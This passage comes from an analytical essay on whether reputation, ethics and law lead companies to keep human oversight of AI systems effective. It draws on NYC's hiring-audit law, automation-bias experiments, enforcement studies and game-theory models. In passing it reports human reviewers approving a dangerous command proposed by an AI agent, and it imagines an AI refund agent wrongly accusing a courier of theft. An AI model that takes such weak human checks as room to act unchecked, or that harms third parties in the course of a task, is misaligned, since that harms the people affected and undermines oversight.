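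These examples are not a random sample, because journalists and researchers tend to write about dramatic failures and famous acts of generosity rather than a company that has quietly paid reviewers for ten years. Nobody knows how often companies keep their voluntary promises about AI oversight.

### How far this applies to operators

Providers probably face more pressure to break promises than most operators do. A provider that pauses could lose its place among the leading companies. The retailer's checks on refusals, by contrast, would cost $219,000 a year in wages and refunds, or about one cent per $100 of sales if it sells $2 billion of goods a year. A rival could hardly win many customers with a discount that small, so competition would be a weak excuse for dropping the checks.

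The argument is more convincing when oversight slows a service that customers want quickly, or when a company has to check every action. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. But oversight can save money. The article also notes that in EY's larger survey, companies with connected controls over their agents reported greater savings, although well-run companies may be better at both controlling agents and saving money.

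In other ways, operators are less likely than providers to keep their word. The handful of providers watch one another closely, and journalists, researchers and their own staff examine changes to their policies. When Anthropic weakened its pledge, the news spread within days. Operators are too numerous for anyone to follow them all, and few have published a promise specific enough to break, so a retailer could halve its team of reviewers without having to change anything on its website.

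The chemical companies are a closer match for operators in this respect. There were many of them, much of the harm fell on people who weren't their customers, and members could adopt the codes on paper without following them. King and Lenox also had a public record of emissions from both members and non-members, which researchers on AI oversight lack. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. An operator may therefore break its promise without anyone being able to prove it.

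Companies can make their promises easier to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months. The retailer could promise to have a person review every refusal over $40, then publish how many refusals people reviewed, how long they spent on each and how many they reversed. If it later cut the time per review from two minutes to ten seconds, customers and journalists could see the change, though the retailer would be free to stop publishing the figures.

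## Whether legal duties produce oversight that works

A law can require a retailer to keep publishing figures about its human reviewers after the figures turn bad. But a legal duty helps people only if companies obey it and change how they work as well as what they file, and if their reviewers then catch the AI system's errors.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to enforce compulsory bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 is a good test of whether operators comply with legal duties about AI, because it binds the employer that uses the software rather than the provider. It doesn't require anyone to review the software's decisions, so it provides little evidence about how well reviewers work.

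According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law allows an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualities the tool assesses.

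The auditor has to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, using the formula

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the retailer's recruitment software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer could publish its 0.75 and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

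For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use the same software and only one needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but outsiders can't check. A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no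 such tool, believes it is exempt or is breaking the law, an ambiguity the researchers call "null compliance". The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

The definition makes the law easy for employers to avoid. If the retailer tells its recruiter to give the software's score no more weight than an applicant's experience, the law no longer applies, even if she never disagrees with the score. Article 22 of the GDPR gives companies a similar incentive to add a person for appearance's sake.

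Almost all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, because anyone who sued them could use a bad ratio as evidence. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.75 raises the yearly chance of a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, for an expected cost of $50,000 a year. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. An employer that cares only about money will publish if its chance of paying that maximum is above about 9%.

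The real chance was probably much lower. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's agency waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work anyway, because applicants can hardly complain about software that the employer never mentioned.

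The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money and staff, a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and a focus on pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools and customer-service chatbots now. Law firms profit from such warnings, but employers had little reason to make that list while nobody was checking.

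Local Law 144 did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. This helps applicants only if the recruiters are fairer than the software they replace, and the law doesn't require employers to publish figures about recruiters.

### What one fine can do

Evidence from the paper industry suggests that stronger enforcement can work quickly. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their wastewater pollution every month, so regulators learned of violations without visiting. Regulators recorded 423 violations and issued 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

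A single fine reduced violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the mill that was. The estimated effect was much smaller in the second year and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that managers don't know how willing a regulator is to punish them, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours. If an audit costs $20,000 and the fine is $500,000, an employer that cares only about money commissions the audit once it thinks its chance of being fined is above 4%. A fine on one well-known employer might raise that estimate from 1% to 5% for every other employer in the city, while unpunished violations lower it again.

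Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills. An extra inspection helped, but far less than an extra fine.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 24 fines. Regulators may also fine a mill after an unusually bad run, when violations would have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward allowed for lasting differences between mills and found that unexplained runs of violations faded within about three months. The average fine came more than five months after the violation, so the natural end of a bad run probably explains little of the fall.

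A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the regulators had a monthly pollution figure for every mill, and a manager who deliberately falsified it could go to prison. Employers don't have to report how many of their software's mistakes their recruiters missed. Fines for failing to do audits would probably produce more audits, but they can't directly deter careless reviewing that the authority never sees.

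### A deadline that moves

Companies also have to believe that a duty will take effect. The EU weakened that belief when it postponed its main oversight duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding, but she thinks the amendments changed little of substance and mainly gave the EU more time.

It is hard to tell from outside whether companies slowed their preparations, because a company that has paused the work looks the same as one that is quietly continuing. A convincing answer would require comparing each company's budget and staffing before and after the announcement.

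The incentive to wait is easier to estimate. Suppose the retailer needs $300,000 to prepare its recruitment software for the new duties. At a 10% discount rate, spending the money sixteen months later saves it about $36,000. If there is also a one in five chance that legislators will drop the duties before then, waiting saves a further $53,000 on average. The chance that the duties will never apply therefore gives the retailer more reason to wait than the delay itself. But a company choosing software now may find it cheaper to plan for human review from the start than to add it in 2027.

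New York's experience gives little reason to think that companies use extra time well. The city postponed the start of Local Law 144 twice, and employers had more than a year and a half between its passage and its enforcement. The students still found very few audits that autumn, but because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, it is impossible to know how many employers were late.

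### Compliance on paper

A company can also obey a law without changing much. The best-known account of how this happens comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but didn't specify what an employer had to do to comply.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman describes how employers responded to ambiguous equal-opportunity law. They opened equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and set up complaint procedures, which showed courts and the public that they took the law seriously. Personnel specialists recommended the same measures across employers until they became normal. Some of these offices changed who got hired and promoted, but others had little effect.

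Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures without asking whether they worked. Companies had in effect helped to set the standard by which courts judged them, a process Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

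In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found the same process in privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's own material. He concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were passing for real protection. Such interviews can explain how symbolic compliance spreads, but they don't measure how much privacy the laws still protect.

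The EU's oversight duties could easily have the same result. The retailer might appoint an oversight officer, give every recruiter an hour's training and file the attendance sheets. An inspector would find everything in order but wouldn't learn whether any recruiter had ever rejected the software's ranking.

Even an audit done honestly can miss discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. An invented example with simple arithmetic shows one way this can happen. The retailer uses the same software for warehouse and office jobs.

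| Jobs | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Office | 80 of 200 (40%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | 0.65 |
| All jobs | 180 of 400 (45%) | 172 of 400 (43%) | 0.96 |

An auditor who looks at all the jobs together sees nothing wrong, although Black applicants for office work do much worse than white ones. New York's rules allow an audit to combine data from different kinds of job, so the retailer could comply by publishing the combined figure of 0.96.

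Some internal measures work. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which measures brought more women and Black people into management. Diversity training did little by itself. Making particular people or a committee responsible for progress did the most and made the other measures work better. Employers that assign responsibility may simply be more committed, but the result suggests that a law requiring a named person to be responsible for oversight would achieve more than one requiring training.

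### What human reviewers miss

Even if the retailer complies in good faith and gives its recruiter training, time and full authority to overrule the software, she may not notice when it is wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how public bodies should use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review. All of them depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's output, and Green argues that most research finds people can't do so reliably. He adds that an ineffective reviewer can do harm by making a bad system look safe and taking the blame when it fails.

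Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of each decision, so his criticism doesn't apply to other controls, such as a limit on payments or a later search of the logs.

An experiment in medicine shows how strong automation bias can be. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

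Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which is more than most recruiters are likely to get. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

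*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) is the experiment closest to the retailer's situation. Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased suggestions, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, although they were free to disagree. However, they had no real vacancy to fill, and a recruiter who must work with the person she hires might assess applicants more carefully.

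These results fit Anthropic's 2026 test, in which most paid testers let a dangerous command through. Review still has some value, since the experienced radiologists got nearly half the misleading cases right. But reviewers also introduce mistakes. If the retailer's software gets 40 of 4,000 applications wrong, a recruiter who catches 45% of those errors corrects 18. If she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 3,960 correct results, she adds about 40 errors, and the total rises from 40 to about 62.

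In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, also questioned how useful a human in the loop is as a safeguard. They suggested that keeping the company accountable for its systems overall matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). A bank accountable in this way can't excuse a bad decision by blaming the junior employee who approved it.

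### Duties that name a result

Defenders of regulation can reply that these failures come from badly written duties. A law could require enough staff, real authority to intervene and a minimum standard of performance, instead of only requiring that a person be present.

A reviewer must be able to overrule the software to be of any use, but the participants in the hiring experiment had complete authority to overrule the AI and seldom did. More staff would help with fatigue, since Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command more often late in a session, but most of them approved it even early on.

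Personal responsibility seems to improve reviewing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors than the others. The effect depends on what people have to answer for, so a recruiter who must explain delays will probably read less carefully.

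A duty to achieve results comes closest to fulfilling the law's purpose, as airport security illustrates. Screeners are trained, work in teams and can stop any passenger. But in 2015 the press revealed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items, including mock explosives, past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A check of staffing and authority would not have detected these failures. The department reassigned the acting head of the screening agency and ordered new training.

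An authority could test recruiters in a similar way by adding strong applications that the software has wrongly ranked near the bottom. If the law required reviewers to rescue 80% of them and the retailer's recruiter rescued 30 out of 50, her rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so she would clearly have fallen short. If she rescued six out of ten, the margin would be about 30 points, too wide to show whether she met the requirement. A small company with few applicants might therefore need months to collect enough cases.

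Whoever chooses the test cases can also make them easy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, which describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire a pollution auditor each year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported that a dirty factory met the standard. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

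The Gujarat experiment is unusually direct evidence that changing how a legal duty works can make it reduce air pollution rather than just produce paperwork. New York City's rules for hiring tools keep the older arrangement, in which employers choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors must not have any other financial interest in the employer, but the city doesn't approve them in advance.

Some of the retailer's decisions would be hard to test even with an independent auditor. An invented job application has a right answer, but when the refund agent accuses a courier of theft, nobody may know whether he took the parcel. The auditor could plant cases in which the records prove the courier innocent. These cases would show whether staff read the records, but not how they handle doubtful cases, which make up much of the work.

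Green proposes that before a public body uses an algorithm, it must justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. Public votes on every retailer's software would be impractical, but a regulator could still demand the evidence for high-risk uses. Small companies would find this expensive. A provider could spread the cost by running one test for hundreds of customers, but the test would use the provider's own reviewers, so its results might not hold for a recruiter who has 36 seconds for each applicant.

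## Whether the motives strengthen or weaken one another

No authority has the resources to test the reviewers at every company that uses AI, so even strict laws depend on most companies checking themselves. Some scholars of regulation conclude that reputation, ethics and law are each too weak alone, and that law should back up the other two. On this fourth view, companies police themselves as long as they do it well, and face penalties if they don't.

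Legal pressure might strengthen a company's reputational and ethical motives for overseeing its AI systems. It might also replace them, so that the company does only the oversight that inspectors can see.

### Law in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite set out the best-known version of this view in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that regulators should combine persuasion with sanctions, arranged in an "enforcement pyramid". According to *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a regulator starts by explaining the purpose of a rule, moves on to warning letters or civil penalties, and ends with criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite recommends trying the lower, cheaper steps until they fail. He thinks companies cooperate at the bottom because they know the regulator can go higher.

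For example, if a regulator learns that an insurer's AI system wrongly denies claims, it might first ask the insurer for a plan to correct the errors. If the errors continued, the regulator could issue a warning, then a fine, and finally an order that only people may deny claims.

A regulator that starts with persuasion saves money to use against the companies that need force. Suppose it supervises 200 insurers and can afford five full prosecutions a year. If it chose among all 200 at random, each would face a 2.5% chance of prosecution. If it persuades 180 of them to comply, each of the other 20 faces a 25% chance.

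Persuasion needs a threat behind it, and Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges in *Responsive regulation and developing economies* that "big sticks are expensive". At the American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. Regulators there fined only about one violation in 18, so a mill that received a warning had little reason to expect a fine.

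Officials who negotiate with the same companies for years may also become too lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation, which could help prevent this. For instance, a patients' organisation could see an insurer's error figures and object if the regulator accepted a weak plan. Mascini (2013) argues in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that later writers largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected Ayres and Braithwaite's wider questions about how to regulate capitalist economies.

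Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social License and Environment Protection*, studied the pulp and paper industry to ask why some companies do more than the law requires. They describe a "social licence", meaning the demands that neighbours, campaigners and the wider public make of a company, whether or not the law supports them. The social licence works partly through reputation, but they say it also works through the law, because public pressure can add to enforcement and lead regulators to tighten the terms of a company's legal licence. People who live near a mill may buy nothing from it, but they can report a bad smell to an inspector or oppose its next permit. Similar routes could help the falsely accused courier.

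Social pressure works only if people notice the company. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) list legal punishment, social pressure and managers' own commitment as influences on companies. These are close to the three motives compared here. They chose trucking as an industry where social pressure falls short. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs* draws on interviews with owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers. Social pressure on these companies was generally weak and regulation remained essential, although some companies responded to pressure. Neighbours can notice a paper mill's smoke and smell, but an AI system has neither, so most operators probably face weak social pressure, as these manufacturers did.

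### When three weak motives are enough

An example with illustrative amounts shows how the motives might add up. A health insurer uses AI to decide claims, and the system wrongly denies 1,000 of them a year. Each wrongful denial costs the claimant $2,000 in loans, missed work and delayed treatment before the insurer pays. The insurer could have its staff review the denials most likely to be wrong. This would cost $400,000 a year and prevent 600 wrongful denials, saving claimants $1.2 million, three times the cost of the review.

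The insurer has three reasons to pay for the review:

- **Reputation.** Each error has a 5% chance of costing it $4,000 in lost business, an expected loss of $200.
- **Law.** Each error has a 10% chance of costing it $4,000 in fines and damages, an expected loss of $400.
- **Ethics.** Its managers count harm to a claimant at 10% of its value, so $2,000 of harm weighs as much with them as a $200 loss to the company.

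It pays for the review if

*C* / *N* < *p* × *R* + *l* × *L* + *w* × *H*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the review and *N* the number of errors it stops. On the right, *p* is the chance of a reputational loss *R*, *l* the chance of a legal loss *L*, and *w* the weight that managers give to the claimant's harm *H*.

| Motives at work | Value to the insurer of stopping one error | Does it pay $667? |
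|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | $200 | No |
| Ethics alone | $200 | No |
| Law alone | $400 | No |
| Reputation and ethics | $400 | No |
| Reputation and law | $600 | No |
| Ethics and law | $600 | No |
| All three | $800 | Yes |

When 10% of errors lead to a legal loss, all three motives together are enough to make the insurer pay for the review, but no two are. If more than 16.7% of errors led to one, the expected legal loss would exceed $667, and the law alone would be enough even if nobody at the insurer cared about claimants or customers.

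Small changes can also end the review. If the reviewers grew careless and stopped fewer than 500 errors a year, each one would cost more than $800 to stop. If the claimants were people whom the insurer's customers had injured in car accidents, the reputational loss would probably be close to zero, since investors seem to expect little penalty for harm to third parties. The total would then fall to $600.

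The example also assumes that the insurer eventually pays every valid claim. If it instead kept $1,500 per error, stopping an error would cost it about $2,167, far more than the three motives together would justify. With the other two motives unchanged, more than 44% of errors would have to lead to legal loss to outweigh that cost.

Finally, the sum assumes that each motive stays the same when another changes. If managers stop caring about claimants once lawyers take over the subject, the total falls from $800 to $600 and the review ends.

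### When a fine replaces a moral reason

Economists call it crowding out when attaching a fine or payment to some conduct weakens people's moral reasons for it. The classic evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested whether a fine would stop parents from coming late.

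For four weeks, researchers recorded how often parents were late to collect their children at ten day-care centres. Six centres then began to charge 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. Lateness rose at the centres with the fine and eventually almost doubled. Those centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center.

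One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them feel that they had paid for her time. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes this as turning extra care into a commodity. Another is that parents hadn't known how a centre would react to repeated lateness, and the small fine showed them how little they had to fear. Either could explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was dropped, because parents would still remember what they had learned.

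The second explanation applies easily to companies. If a law sets a low maximum fine, an insurer learns the most that its errors can cost, which may be less than its managers had feared.

The study covered ten centres and one small fine, so it doesn't show that large fines backfire. A French city that later fined parents for collecting their children late got the opposite result. The city had involved parents in the plan and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a similar approach, with an explanation first and a serious sanction at the end, but it is hard to tell which feature of the city's scheme made the difference.

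Companies may also have less of a moral motive to lose than parents do. A finance director who always treated wrongful denials as a cost will respond to a fine as economists expect, by trying to reduce them. Regulation is probably more likely to weaken the moral motive of the staff who do the checking. A reviewer who reads denied claims carefully because sick people are waiting may read them less carefully once her main task is to complete a form for the regulator.

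A weak law could then do harm. Suppose the managers of another insurer count claimants' harm at 30%, or $600 per error. With $200 from reputation, the total is $800, and the company pays for the review without any law. A new law with an expected penalty of $200 would raise the total to $1,000 if the motives simply added up. If the law displaced the ethical motive entirely, the total would fall to $400 and the review would end.

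A stronger penalty can offset crowding out. At the first insurer, raising the chance of legal loss from 10% to just under 12% would make up for a complete loss of ethical motive. Crowding out is therefore a better argument against small fines than against regulation in general.

### Self-regulation under a regulator's eye

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme failed to speed up its members' progress on pollution when nobody punished them for falling short. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked whether voluntary promises work better when a regulator is watching. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations.

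Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's own sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement that deters.

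The first finding supports the idea of law in reserve, because regular inspections seem to help companies keep their promises. The second resembles the day-care result, because a direct threat may produce promises that companies don't mean. But the threat may not have weakened anyone's motive, since keen facilities may have volunteered before anyone threatened them. Either way, the finding about companies with poor records is a problem for supporters of self-regulation, because those companies most need to improve.

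Customers can also monitor whether companies follow a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified under international management standards. How closely these companies followed the standards depended on their own abilities and on what their customers wanted, how much the customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers. An operator certified for managing AI might similarly follow the standard more closely for a bank that inspects its logs than for a customer that only asks to see the certificate.

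Law can also discourage a company from looking for its own errors. An insurer that searches last year's denials for mistakes creates a list that claimants' lawyers may later obtain. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces this problem by lowering penalties for companies that find, promptly report and correct their own violations. The EU AI Act offers a weaker incentive, since it only requires authorities to consider self-reporting when they set a fine.

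### The nuclear industry's inspections of itself

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents it as a surprising success of self-regulation. According to slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the share of possible output that a typical reactor could deliver rose from 63% to 92% over the period. Training, equipment and government rules also changed in those years, so the whole rise can't be attributed to INPO.

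Rival companies police one another because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against them all, which is what Rees's title refers to. The Price-Anderson Act also ties them together financially by requiring every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant. Devanney, a critic of the government regulator, writes that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He credits INPO's inspectors with the industry's improvement and dismisses the government's as paper-pushers. But Congress created the shared liability he describes, so even his account gives law an important role.

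The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also make INPO's criticism more effective. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the owner's top executives left the following year.

Ellis's slides describe self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient", and INPO still works alongside the regulator, the NRC. They worked together on the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Others worry that government oversight is too weak. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argues that the nuclear industry can't be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to regulate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed letting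 plants' own assessments replace some of the NRC's engineering inspections, which look for hidden faults that its other basic inspections may miss.

Few AI operators are in a similar position. INPO had 26 members when Ellis made his slides, including every American nuclear utility, whereas thousands of companies use AI agents. If one retailer's agent slanders a courier, no other retailer has to pay or fears closure. The few providers of the most capable models are closer to that position, because a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them.

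### Models of users, media and regulators

Some researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study how reputation and law might interact in AI. In these models, companies, users and others tend to copy whatever behaviour has worked best. The numbers are invented, so the models show what follows from their assumptions, not how often it happens. They concern AI developers, who are providers rather than operators, and the people who use their products.

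Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled users, developers and regulators. A developer gains by making its product safe if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the punishment for an unsafe product, *x* the share of users who adopt AI, *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* the extra cost of safety. With a punishment of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, *x* × *z* must exceed one-third. For example, 60% adoption and 60% enforcement would be just enough.

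Enforcement costs regulators money, and in the basic model they gain nothing from it, so in the long run none of them enforces the rules and even a very heavy punishment deters nobody. Paying regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle in which developers become safe, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return. The better solution is for users to adopt AI only when regulators have a good reputation, because regulators' funding in the model depends on adoption. This worked when enforcement cost 0.5 and adoption brought regulators 4, but failed when enforcement cost 5.

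*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either developers or regulators. Accurate reporting on developers leads users to avoid unsafe products and developers to make safe ones, which leaves regulators little to do. Reporting on regulators strengthens enforcement. Reputation can therefore replace law or support it, depending on whom journalists investigate.

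Journalists need a reason to investigate. In the model, a journalist who doesn't investigate can still guess. If guesses are right half the time and all users follow the journalist's advice, investigating is worthwhile only when the reputation at stake (the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong) is more than twice the cost of the investigation. Balabanova and colleagues therefore recommend more openness from developers and regulators, which would make investigations cheaper.

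In Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, there is no regulator at all. The payoffs in their model imply that safety pays a developer if

*g* × (2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

where *g* is the share of users who follow a careful news source, *q* the chance that the source is right about a product, *b* what the developer earns from a user who adopts the product, and *c* the extra cost of safety for each user it meets. Suppose a user is worth $100 and the source is right 90% of the time. If every user follows it, safety pays as long as it costs less than $80 per user. If half of them do, the limit is $40. A source that is right only half the time has no effect.

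This system also tends to cycle. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for careful news, and unsafe developers take advantage of them until users start paying again. When the researchers tried more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to a permanent state in which developers made only unsafe products and nobody used them. A version with smaller populations and occasional random changes of behaviour could escape that state.

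Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to users, and they note that harm to society, such as biased decisions that hurt minorities, would need a different model. In their model, a developer whose product harmed only third parties would lose no users, however accurate the news.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with a developer repeatedly and decide how often to check its behaviour, with trust defined as checking less often. In the model, safe AI became widely used when the penalty for unsafe products exceeded the extra cost of safety and it was practical for users to check at least occasionally. Both conditions matter partly because users who check can leave an unsafe developer after one bad experience, but once they trust everyone, only the penalty gives a developer a reason to stay safe.

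All four papers share several authors and methods, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The developers in their models care only about their own payoffs, so the models can't show whether law crowds out ethical commitment. The models are more useful for identifying a common weakness, which is that those who monitor developers have less reason to do so when things are going well. An authority with a fixed duty to inspect could keep monitoring after customers and journalists have lost interest.

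### How disclosure connects law and reputation

A company's reputation can suffer only from what people find out. Johnston, a legal scholar, argues that if all companies want to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, markets won't produce the information they need. Because private certifiers may not be trustworthy either, he sees liability for false or misleading statements as a fundamental question. But a company can avoid such liability by saying nothing, unless the law requires it to publish particular figures.

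Los Angeles County imposed such a duty on restaurants in 1998, when it began to make them display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspection scores rose. Early research credited the grades with a fall of about 20% in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but later research attributed the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the change. So although restaurants clearly improved what inspectors graded, it is less clear that diners became safer.

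Disclosure could make up for a missing ethical motive at the insurer. Suppose publishing its error rate doubled the chance that an error costs it business, from 5% to 10%. The expected reputational loss would rise to $400 per error. Adding the $400 legal loss gives $800, enough to justify the review even if managers cared nothing about claimants.

Lawmakers have to choose carefully which figure insurers must publish. If the law required insurers to publish how many denials their own reviewers overturned, an insurer that corrected 600 errors would look worse than a rival that reviewed no denials and reported zero. An independent estimate of the remaining errors would be a better figure. If each insurer started with 20,000 denials, 1,000 of them wrong, the careful insurer would be left with 400 wrong denials out of 19,400. In a random sample of 500 from each, an independent reviewer who recognised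 every error would expect to find about 10 at the careful insurer and 25 at its rival. That difference is large enough that the samples would usually show which insurer was better.

Most patients would never read these figures, but an employer choosing health insurance for thousands of workers might, as might a broker or a journalist. People injured by an insured driver would gain less from customers' reactions. They would benefit most if a regulator used the figures to decide which insurers to inspect, and if campaigners used them to press for stricter rules.
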